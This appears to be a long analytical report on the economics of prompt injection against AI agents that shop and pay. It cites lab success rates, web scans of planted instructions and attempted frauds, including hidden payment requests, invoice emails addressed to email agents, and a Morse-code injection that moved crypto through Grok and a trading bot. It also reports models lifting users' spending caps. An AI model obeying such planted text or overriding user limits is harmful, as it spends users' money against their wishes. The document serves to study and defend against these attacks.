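| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Computer screen | Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 5.1% |
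| Computer screen | Opus 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The browser test is the one most like shopping. It used attacks by professional testers in 129 simulated web environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic chose the environments so that the agent always saw the attack. An attack has to get past two safeguards. One program inspects what the agent reads and flags text that looks like planted instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent can carry them out.

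Even with zero successes in 1,290 attempts, the true success rate could be about 0.2% if the attempts were independent. Attempts in the same environment are probably alike, so the uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also has an interest in good results, and these safeguards protect only people who use its products with them switched on.

Progress isn't steady, either. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but was about as easy to mislead in the browser without safeguards. It was misled 29.7% of the time, while the smaller Sonnet 5 was misled only 0.9% of the time. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on all of its prompt injection tests, but had a new weakness. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model had become worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in.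 A criminal could exploit that only by getting a person to copy the text, which is much like an ordinary scam.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for OpenAI's models as in the 2025 competition. The models rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

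Anthropic also compared models from several companies on 1,130 attacks from a later round of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were higher for cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family, at 30.4% and 43.9%, and a company that offers a free agent has a reason to run it on a cheap model. Cheap models are improving too, and Pogorelec reported that Haiku 5.5 was much better at ignoring hidden commands.

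### One try and many

With enough tries, an attacker who rarely succeeds will usually succeed in the end. If each try works with chance p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula's, as the table shows. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat and the rest from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

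| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly on some tasks and hardly ever on others, so more tries on a hard task achieve little. CAISI found something similar when it repeated five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but if each try had an independent 57% chance, an attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Success varied widely between tasks, so an attacker does better to choose an easy task than to persist with a hard one.

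The same model can also get very different scores. The Decoder's 4.7% for Opus 4.5 is about nine times the 0.5% that Dziemian and colleagues measured in their competition. The Decoder's figure covers attacks that the testing company Gray Swan had rated very strong, while the competition counted every attempt, including weak ones.

A thief who attacks through a web page seldom gets many tries at the same user, but can test many texts in private and put only the best one on the page. The success rate over many tries indicates how easily the thief can find a text that works. The success rate on the page depends on how often that text works again, which could be much higher than the rate for one random try. Private testing has limits, because the thief doesn't know exactly how the company has set up its agent, and the company may notice an account that keeps sending attacks.

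### What the measured rates do to the cost

With 10,000 visits at 1 cent each and a fixed cost of 500 dollars, the total cost averages 6 cents per visit, so a success costs 6 cents divided by p. The next table shows this cost for some of the measured rates. The attacker keeps 15 dollars per success, so the attack loses money wherever a success costs more than that.

| Rate at which the agent follows the text | Where the rate comes from | Cost per success if one user in 20 approves | Cost per success if the agent pays unasked |
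|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5% | Opus 4.8 in a browser, model alone | $3.81 | $0.19 |
| 3.7% | Opus 5 in a browser, model alone | $32 | $1.62 |
| 3.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, one try | $39 | $1.94 |
| 0.2% | Opus 5, one try | $600 | $30 |
| 0.08% | Opus 4.8 in a browser, with safeguards | $1,500 | $75 |

When users approve each payment, the attack loses money if the agent follows the attacker's text less than about 8% of the time. When the agent pays without asking, the threshold is 0.4%. The best-protected agents follow the text less often than either threshold. A thief would have to look for weaker agents or for users who have turned approval off. There are probably few such users, so collecting 10,000 visits from their agents would take much longer.

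These rates come from tests in which the agent always saw the attack. On a real page, the agent may never read the planted text, and most of the text planted so far is probably cruder than what professional testers write.

The costs are also different for someone who adds planted text to a scam page that already has visitors. If the addition takes an afternoon's work, worth 60 dollars, and the visits cost nothing extra, the attacker needs 40,000 agent visits to break even at a 0.2% rate with one user in 20 approving. That is a lot for one page, but a gang could reach it by putting the same text on thousands of pages.

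This progress has little effect on sellers. The tests measure whether an agent does something harmful that its user didn't ask for, such as sending files to outsiders. An agent that recommends one kettle over another because of a flattering description does nothing the safeguards would block.

### One text, millions of agents and one fix

Anthropic points out that a single text on a public page can mislead any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose victims. This is most valuable to the attacker when one agent dominates the market, as Muse does in shopping.

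Attacks can also carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues found families of attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker could therefore pay to break the strongest model and then use the same attack on many of the others at no extra cost. An attack that is cheap to develop but works only on a weak model has far fewer targets. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model, and none worked on any of the closed commercial models.

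But identical agents also get the same fix at the same time. The work-averse attacker can keep using an old exploit because computer owners are slow to install fixes. An agent, however, runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change the model or add a filter, and the attack text stops working for everybody within hours.

Suppose, as in the break-even example, that a criminal has paid the fixed cost of 500 dollars and earns 14 cents per visit after the cost of the visit. The income stops when the provider deploys a fix. The table shows the profit for a small-scale criminal with 400 agent visits a week and a large-scale one with 5,000.

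| Time until the fix | Profit with 400 visits a week | Profit with 5,000 visits a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −$388 | $900 |
| 9 weeks | $4 | $5,800 |
| 26 weeks | $956 | $17,700 |

If the fix comes after two weeks, the small criminal loses 78 cents of every dollar spent on F, while the large one nearly triples the money. The small criminal needs nine weeks to break even. Attackers don't know in advance when a fix will come, but because profit grows in proportion to time, they only need to estimate the average time to a fix. Quick fixes therefore discourage small operators most, and the attackers who remain are those who can bring in a lot of traffic at once.

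Renting a tool reduces an attacker's loss if the agent's provider quickly blocks the attack. At 150 dollars a month, the small criminal would lose only 38 dollars after two weeks and could then stop. The seller would have to find a new attack text, but could spread that cost over all the subscribers. But a widely used tool is also easier to detect, since the agent's provider can subscribe too.

The criminal has to pay for a new text after each fix, so frequent fixes turn F into a running cost. If a replacement costs 500 dollars and lasts two weeks, the criminal spends 250 dollars a week and needs about 1,800 visits a week to cover it. If a language model can find a replacement for 10 dollars, 36 visits a week are enough. Cheap replacements could therefore cancel much of the advantage of quick fixes, as long as there are still working texts to find. Such texts are becoming harder to find on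 the best models. Developers also use automated attackers to look for weaknesses before release, as Anthropic does with Gray Swan's tool Shade.

Model updates can stop an attack that nobody has noticed. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5, and an attack text tuned to the older model might not work on the newer one. For comparison, the exploits in Allodi's market typically lasted six months before a new one appeared, and the old ones often kept working after that.

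A provider has to notice an attack before it can deliberately fix it, and mostly it will notice because victims complain. Suppose it acts after 100 complaints. If one victim in ten complains, the criminal gets 1,000 successes before the fix, whether that takes a week or a year. After paying for the visits and the fixed cost, the criminal keeps 13,500 dollars. If half complain, the criminal gets only 200 successes and keeps 2,300 dollars. Beyond a certain size, more traffic only brings the fix sooner. The criminal can earn more by taking amounts that users overlook, or by collecting as much as possible in the days between the hundredth complaint and the fix.

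## What are attackers already doing to AI agents?

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the attack and make sure the agent sees it. On the live web, they have to find planted text among billions of pages, then guess who wrote it and why. Several teams searched in 2026 and found thousands of planted instructions, but very few that could earn anyone money.

### One page in 124,000

The most detailed count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The pages make up about half of the October 2025 data in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit collects every month.

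They first searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of them variations on telling an AI to ignore its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. They then grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were real instructions, found on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

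About one page in 124,000 in the archive contains planted instructions. If the agents that can make payments made their estimated 40 million weekly visits to random pages in the archive, they would encounter planted instructions about 320 times a week. The real number is probably lower, because agents mostly follow search results and the planted text is mostly on obscure sites. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and were concentrated on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. An attacker who works to push a page up the search results could reach agents much more often than this average.

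Common Crawl finds pages mainly by following links, so the researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet's addresses directly. Those searches added 3,312 instructions and many more hosts, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

The number of hosts overstates the number of people involved. One instruction, which tells an AI to repeat the same text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Nearly all of these hosts seem to have sent it in the same unusual place, so one person or one piece of software may be responsible. Copying is common overall. Grouping together instructions that differ only in a few words gives 363 templates, and 54 of those made up 95% of all cases.

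### Pranks, keep-out signs and a little advertising

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by their apparent purpose. An instruction can have several purposes, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
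| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a site, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers based these categories on what they found, and none of them involves stealing through payments. Most of the attackers seem to be website owners who resent AI companies copying their work, or who want to catch bots filling in their forms. They earn nothing from these attacks, so the break-even condition can't predict when they will act.

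Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% came from people who post job advertisements or marketplace listings on someone else's site. Only 220 instructions, less than 2%, were in comments and similar contributions from users. This low share is one of the study's more reassuring findings, because a thief who wanted agent visits without building a website would most likely post comments on popular pages.

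Promotion looks even rarer when counted by host. More than a third of these instructions tell AI systems to cite a particular page as the authority on its subject, and all but one of those came from a single website. Instructions to write only positive reviews appeared on 85 hosts, and 23 hosts had text meant to help a job applicant get past an automated screener.

The count includes only text that gives an AI an order, so recommendation manipulation may still be as common as the history of search-engine spam suggests. A shop that buys fake reviews or fills its pages with flattering comparisons uses none of the 3,963 phrases. The count would probably also have missed the companies that Microsoft caught asking assistants to remember them as trusted sources, since their requests read like ordinary ones.

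Planted text also stays up for a long time. The researchers checked the affected pages against older copies in the Internet Archive. Planted instructions already appeared on 93% of the pages with a copy from three months earlier and 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. This fits pranks and copyright notices, which nobody has a reason to take down. Scam sites usually disappear much sooner. The study started from pages that existed in October 2025, so it couldn't have found a page that appeared and vanished during the year.

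Two later scans of less familiar places found even less. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) searched the headers of 217 million page responses from September 2026. A header is text that a web server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. The search found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems, but almost all of these pointed agents to another file. Only 30 sites sent planted instructions, and 22 of those were pranks. Andrews's employer, Signals Corps, sells protection for AI agents, so it had little to gain from reporting so few attacks.

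The other place is llms.txt, a file that a website can use to describe itself to AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of these files and found planted instructions in a few. Signals Corps found two such attempts among 113,457 sites. An agent that looks for an llms.txt file will probably take it seriously, so the file would be an obvious place for an attacker to start.

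### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text works. They picked 100 different instructions at random from their collection and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model got each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

The models followed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6%. If that rate held for the 320 weekly encounters estimated above, it would mislead about five agents a week, and most of them would do something silly, such as listing random numbers.

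The format of the page mattered a great deal.

| What the model received | Instruction followed | Model failed to answer properly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous format, particularly for small models, which followed the instruction 8% of the time. According to the researchers, the code shows that somebody hid the text, whereas a plain-text instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

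Part of the difference arises because a page's code can be very long, and some models ran out of room and gave no usable answer, so they had no chance to obey. If we leave out those failures, the rates are still only about 1.4% for the page's code and 0.3% for the full response, so format does seem to matter. The developer of an agent chooses the format, which makes it one of the easier defences to adopt.

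Models that recognised an attack did not always resist it. Closed commercial models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their trials, but in six cases a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates can't serve as p, the chance of success per visit. The models had no tools and could only write a summary, so the results don't show whether they would have spent money. Most of the instructions were also pranks that nobody had tuned to any model. Professional testers got much higher rates against some unprotected models.

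Andrews ran a smaller test of the same kind on three Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool. By default, the models did not act on planted headers they came across during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a website was up. They obeyed the headers in 7 of 9 runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions, which suggests that a careless request can undo much of a model's resistance.

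### A 32% rise from an unknown base

Only one of these studies repeated its search at different dates. Google scanned several monthly Common Crawl archives, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. Google reported that cases in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

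If the rise continued at that pace, malicious cases would triple every year. But Google didn't publish the number it started from. A rise from 25 malicious cases in November to 33 in February could easily be due to chance, while a rise from 250 to 330 probably wouldn't be. Even the larger rise could come from a single person, because one website owner can copy the same text onto hundreds of pages. The archives also differ in size from month to month, and Google didn't say whether its figure allows for that.

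Among the malicious cases, Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a website author running an experiment. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale. It expected both the number and the quality of attempts to grow soon.

This observation is useful because anyone could have copied the methods from a paper for free, just as anyone could have used AOHell in 1995.

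### Pages that try to make agents pay

Security companies look for the worst cases, and they found some pages with requests for money. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a dozen live examples in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026. In April, Sewani described ten more for the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. In July, Zscaler analysed pages with requests for cryptocurrency. The table lists the attempts to get an agent to pay.

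| What the planted text asks for | Sum | How the money would move | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a licence key for a software library | $3 | Card or cryptocurrency | Zscaler |
| Buying a pair of running shoes | $45 | Card or cryptocurrency | Unit 42 |
| Sending money to a PayPal account | $5,000 | PayPal | Unit 42 and Sewani |
| Donating to a site with 3D models | Not given | Card | Unit 42 |
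| Donating through a payment link | Not given | Card | Sewani |
| Subscribing the user to a site's paid plan | Not given | The site's own subscription page | Unit 42 |

The companies' lists overlap, so adding their totals would count some attackers twice. Unit 42 and Sewani found the 5,000-dollar request on the same website, and the running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites linked to the licence-key scam.

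Sewani took the exact sum and the step-by-step directions in the PayPal case as signs that its author meant to use it immediately, but I doubt that.

The sum is about ten times what agents spend on an average trip, so almost any user or payment company would notice it. Investigators can also trace a PayPal account to its owner. A thief who had thought about cashing out would ask for less, so the page looks more like a joke or a test than a serious attempt at theft.

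Several of Sewani's other cases also look like jokes. One tells the AI to write a poem about corn, and another tells it to include the word "cows" in its summary. A third is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as a disguise in case someone inspects the code. A fourth tells the AI to provide a secret key but not to reveal "the flag", the term for the prize in hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle. The donation requests and the paid plan may come from site owners who want extra income and have gone too far in asking for it.

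Sewani argued that the same wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more copying than that, mostly among pranks and copyright notices, but said their data showed no coordination. Repeated wording can also come from people copying each other's jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

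### The three-dollar licence key

The licence-key scam is the best documented case with a plausible way to make money. Its author built a page that looks like the documentation for a piece of Python software and filled it with search terms so that it would appear in searches for that software. Hidden text on the page tells AI agents that they need a $3 developer key to fix an error. The agent can pay by card through the payment company Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a made-up key.

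People who open the page in a browser see the same two payment options, so the scam doesn't depend on agents. The hidden text costs little to add, and a few successes would cover that cost.

A 3-dollar charge has the usual advantages of a small payment, but the attacker would need about 670 of them a month to match the 2,000 dollars from the old scam in the break-even example. Each dispute would also carry a 15-dollar fee, equal to the income from five other payments.

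Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which had tools for browsing and paying, fake money and no spending limit. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. We can't infer from this what share of real agents would pay, because the result counts models rather than users, Zscaler didn't report how often it repeated the test, and its agent never had to ask anyone for approval.

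The wallet on this page had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suggested that the page's author may have used the wallet in earlier scams. So there is no public evidence that an agent paid in cryptocurrency. Some agent or developer may have paid by card, which leaves no public record.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that agents have already lost money to this scam, though headlines can give that impression. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, not a theft. Nine of the ten leading models tested got around their users' rules and lifted spending caps, so a cap protects the user only if the agent cannot change it.

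Zscaler traced the scam to ten projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, each of which leads to a similar website. Their names advertise help with errands people might give an agent, such as restaurant bookings, visa applications and limited sneaker releases. Unit 42 had reported one of the sites four months earlier. Someone is apparently trying different kinds of bait, as a criminal would to find one that makes money. An experimenter might do the same, and the hidden text on the running-shoe page includes a warning that the agent will fail a test if it doesn't buy.

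Zscaler also found a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency. Hidden text on the copy tells AI systems to name it as the official site and rank it first. None of the 26 models tested accepted the copy as genuine when the researchers also gave them the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the copy alone. Comparing a page with the official site is thus a good defence against this kind of attack, at least for well-known brands.

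### An advertisement written for its reviewer

The most elaborate page in these reports was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 found in December 2025. It had a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI system that the advertisement had already passed review, rather than to influence shopping agents. The scammer hid some attempts in invisible text, encoded others, and repeated the message in several languages. Some attempts carried labels naming the technique.

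The likely target was the software that advertising companies use to screen out scams. If the software approves the page, the scammer can show it to people, who then pay as they would in any other scam. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertising system.

Attacking an ad-reviewing system is a sensible place for a scammer to start. The scam on people continues, so the scammer gives up no income by trying, and already has a way to collect the money. The attack doesn't depend on how many AI shopping agents are in use, because one mistake by one reviewing system could put the advertisement in front of thousands of people. This may be why the scammer put so much more work into it than went into the other pages.

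It also suggests that criminals may first make money from prompt injection by getting their existing scams past automated checks. Such an attack would cost victims money without involving their agents, and the victims would have no way of knowing about the injection.

### Alarmed companies and blind scans

Security companies sell protection against these attacks, so they gain if readers worry. Unit 42 and Sewani both wrote that attackers were actively weaponising prompt injection, but in Unit 42's own data the most common purpose was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, only about 1% of the instructions contained destructive commands. Unit 42 published percentages without the number of cases behind them, and a company that searches for malicious pages will find a higher share of them than a random sample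 would.

Unit 42 can rarely see whether an attack succeeded, so it also rates each case by the harm a successful attack would do. A joke about deleting a database, hidden on a hobby website, therefore counts as critical. These ratings help a company decide what to guard against, but they don't measure how likely the harm is. The university researchers, who had no product to sell, concluded that prompt injection on web pages is real and widespread enough to deserve attention, but not yet a dominant threat.

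The problem could also be larger than it looks, because web scans miss text in images. Khodayari and colleagues' list of phrases would miss most instructions in languages other than English, and Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. Google said people had found planted instructions on social media, but it left those for a separate study.

Email is probably a bigger gap, since scammers already work there and an archive of public web pages would not contain their emails. In a Forcepoint test, according to ReversingLabs, hidden text in an email changed an AI's summary of it, and nothing in the summary warned the reader. This was a laboratory test on a single summariser without safeguards. But *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and Proofpoint both describe criminals developing tools that can produce such emails.

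A criminal can also show planted text only to agents. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself to every site it visits, so a site can easily send it a harmless version of a page. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them labelled the crawler as one. Nothing suggests that these sites were doing anything wrong, and spotting a crawler that identifies itself is much easier than spotting an agent in an ordinary browser. But sites already routinely check whether a visitor is an AI bot, which is the first step in showing planted text only to agents.

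Attackers can hide a page from scans, but if they were stealing through agents on a large scale, users would notice the missing money and complain to their banks and to the companies that make the agents. Small thefts could go unnoticed for longer, particularly charges of a few dollars among the purchases of people who let their agents pay without asking. The scans and reports are therefore decent evidence against large-scale theft, but weak evidence against a few criminals stealing small sums.

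The same argument is less reassuring about dishonest sellers. A buyer who gets a slightly worse kettle has nothing to report, so neither the scans nor complaints would reveal how common the practice is.

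## When will each kind of attack pay?

Web scans can count planted pages but can't show which ones make money, so a forecast has to start from what an attack costs and what it could bring in.

### Fifty successes a month

Suppose a newcomer to crime pays 150 dollars a month to rent one of the injection tools that Proofpoint found, and uses it to ask agents for 3 dollars, the sum in the licence-key scam. The two figures come from different reports about different criminals, so this is only an illustration.

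The newcomer needs 50 payments a month to cover the rent. That takes 5,000 visits by agents able to pay if 1% of those visits end in a payment, or 625 if 8% do.

A criminal who gives up an old scam that earns 3,000 dollars a month needs to take in 3,150 dollars a month to do as well as before. That requires 1,050 payments, or 105,000 visits if 1% of them lead to a payment. The next table starts from the newcomer's case and changes one input at a time.

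| Change | Payments needed per month | Visits needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% success, no disputes, no old scam) | 50 | 5,000 |
| 8% of visits succeed | 50 | 625 |
| 0.2% of visits succeed | 50 | 25,000 |
| Each payment is 10 dollars | 15 | 1,500 |
| Only one rented tool in three works | 150 | 15,000 |
| One victim in ten disputes the charge | 125 | 12,500 |
| One victim in seven disputes the charge | 350 | 35,000 |
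| The criminal gives up 3,000 dollars a month | 1,050 | 105,000 |

The old scam's income changes the answer most, by a factor of 21. But that income doesn't affect the answer for a criminal who can add planted text to an existing scam page and earn from both.

Disputes are the only input in the table that can make the attack hopeless at any volume. If a share x of victims dispute the charge, the criminal loses those payments and also pays the 15-dollar fee on each, so the average payment brings in

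3 × (1 − x) − 15x = 3 − 18x

The profit reaches zero when one victim in six complains. A 10-dollar charge would stay profitable until 40% of victims complained, though more people would notice it. A criminal who can collect in cryptocurrency avoids disputes, but few shoppers' agents have a wallet that holds it.

### The forecast, attack by attack

The table gives a forecast for the five main ways of making money from a misled agent. Both date ranges assume that shopping by agents grows 2.7-fold each year, the pace needed to reach the lower end of Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030.

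| Attack | Does it pay now? | Main obstacle | What would change that | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation manipulation | Almost certainly | None for most sellers | Penalties from AI developers could stop it paying | Already |
| Fake shops adapted to agents | Perhaps for the largest | Few orders come from agents | Agents place about 0.3% of the shop's orders | Between now and late 2029 |
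| Small payments | Probably not | Few agents would complete the payment | 0.7 to 6 million such agents, against about 0.2 million now | 2028 to 2030 |
| Account theft | Unclear | Low resale prices | A measured gain from adding hidden text to phishing | No date |
| Large transfers | In rare cases | People approve most of them | Agents that release large payments alone | No date |

**Recommendation manipulation.** A seller that spends 100 dollars on a new product description and makes 15 dollars per sale needs seven extra sales to recover the cost. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, rewriting a description raised a product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. With gains of that size, the seller would recover its money after about 125 to 260 purchases in which an AI chose between its product and others.

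Purchases that agents make themselves may be too few to cover the cost of a new product description. Agents placed between 22,000 and 535,000 American orders on Black Friday, spread over every kind of product. But the same description also reaches the roughly 500 million people whose assistants read the web and recommend things. Nobody has measured on real shoppers whether a new description affects assistants' recommendations as it affected agents' purchases. If the effect is similar, a modest shop should cover the cost quickly.

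Penalties could make manipulation unprofitable. A shop that earns 2,000 dollars a month through AI recommendations might gain another 100 by manipulating them. If the assistant's developer stops recommending offenders for a month, manipulation stops paying once the monthly chance of detection exceeds 5%. Developers could detect hidden instructions at that rate, but they could hardly do the same for flattering descriptions.

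**Fake shops** already make money from people, so the question is when their owners will start designing them for agents. Suppose adapting a shop takes an afternoon's work, worth $60, and the shop keeps $20 per order after refunds. Three extra orders would cover the work. If the changes double the number of agents that buy, a shop with 1,000 orders breaks even if three of them (0.3%) already come from agents.

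Published estimates of agents' share of American orders fall on either side of the 0.3% threshold, at 0.4% and 0.016%. If the higher estimate is right, a large fake shop could profit from the work today. If the lower one is right and the share grows 2.7-fold each year, it would reach 0.3% in late 2029. The threshold could arrive sooner for fake shops than for honest ones, because assistants sometimes recommend fake shops by name.

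**Small payments.** The number of visits depends on how many agents would complete a payment once misled. About 195,000 would, by the rough estimates for December 2026. These are the 100,000 agents that pay without asking, plus one in twenty of the other 1.9 million that can pay.

If each agent opens 20 unfamiliar pages a week, and one in every 100,000 of those visits is to a criminal's page, the criminal gets about 170 visits a month. To cover the rent from so few visits, planted text would have to mislead the agent 30% of the time. Anthropic's testers reached that rate against Opus 4.8 in a browser, but only with its safeguards off.

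At 8%, the criminal needs 3.7 times as many visits, which, at the assumed growth rate, would come by spring 2028. At 1%, the criminal needs 30 times as many, which would take until spring 2030. In either case, a criminal who had to give up $3,000 a month from an old scam would wait about three years longer.

Two guesses matter a great deal here: the estimate of agents and the share of visits a gang draws. If the last three steps in the estimate of agents were each three times too low, the attack would already cover its rent at a success rate of about 2%. If they were each three times too high, the 1% date would move to late 2032. A gang that drew one visit in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 would break even today at a success rate of about 3%. Anthropic measured 3.1% for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, and at that rate the gang would earn almost nothing beyond its rent.

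**Account theft.** Criminals already hide text in phishing emails, though mostly to get past filters. Microsoft (2026) was searching email for hidden prompt injection when its detector began flagging finance-themed phishing, with a sharp rise on February 9, 2026. The senders were evading filters with invisible characters, which researchers knew as a way to pass secret instructions to AI systems. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks that buried the message in harmless hidden text to evade filters.

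At first, most prompt injections had the same aim. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injections they had seen in real attacks tried to make AI security tools rate a message as harmless. These attacks still use an old scam to target people.

By October, some phishing emails were written for the recipient's AI assistant as well as the recipient. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda found. The visible part of the email offered a password-protected attachment, which led to malware or a stolen login. The hidden part could make an AI assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent when it summarised the inbox, so a person who had overlooked the email might open it. Barracuda did not say how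 many people received it.

Adding hidden text to an email costs a phisher almost nothing, but it gives filters one more thing to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recipient in ten reads summaries written by an assistant, and that an urgent summary doubles the chance that these recipients fall for the email. The phisher gets 10% more victims, but loses overall if the hidden text causes filters to stop more than about 9% of the emails.

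Attackers can also exploit a bank's own assistant. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent two euro cents to a customer of the Dutch bank Bunq, with planted text in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the text and could pass on a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. Assuming a stolen login is worth five euros, one in 250 of these two-cent attempts would have to work for the attacker to break even.

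A company that sells security for AI agents ran the test as a demonstration and helped Bunq secure the assistant. A real thief would also need customers' account numbers and a bank account to send from, which the police could trace. No one has published a success rate for either route on real customers, so there is no basis for predicting when either will pay.

**Large transfers.** Fraudsters already take large sums from companies through invoice fraud without using agents. In September, Microsoft (2026) described more than a million emails in which a criminal posed as the chief executives of various companies. Each email asked the company's accounts department for nearly 50,000 dollars. If one company paid and the criminal kept half, a million emails would bring in about 25,000 dollars, compared with the roughly four dollars per million emails that the Storm botnet's owners earned.

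A criminal with that income has good reason to add to it and little reason to give it up. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoice-fraud emails that the security company Sublime Security caught on October 22. The emails asked financial controllers to pay about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice to the target's own accounts department, where an invoice from a colleague would look more trustworthy than one from a stranger.

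If the fraudster keeps half of each payment, raising the chance of success by one in a million is worth 4.4 cents per email, far more than an email costs to send. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes attacks on email agents as fairly new. Some of the AI models that Sublime tested never mentioned the text hidden in the emails, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Sublime caught the emails, so they are evidence that someone tried the attack, not that it made money.

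The one well-known successful attack involved cryptocurrency. In May 2026 somebody posted a message in Morse code on X, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, decoded it. Bankrbot, a trading bot connected to a wallet, treated Grok's output as an order and sent about 150,000 dollars in tokens, according to *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026). Zealynx adds that an earlier version of the bot had a rule against transfers triggered by Grok's replies, but the developers removed it before launch.

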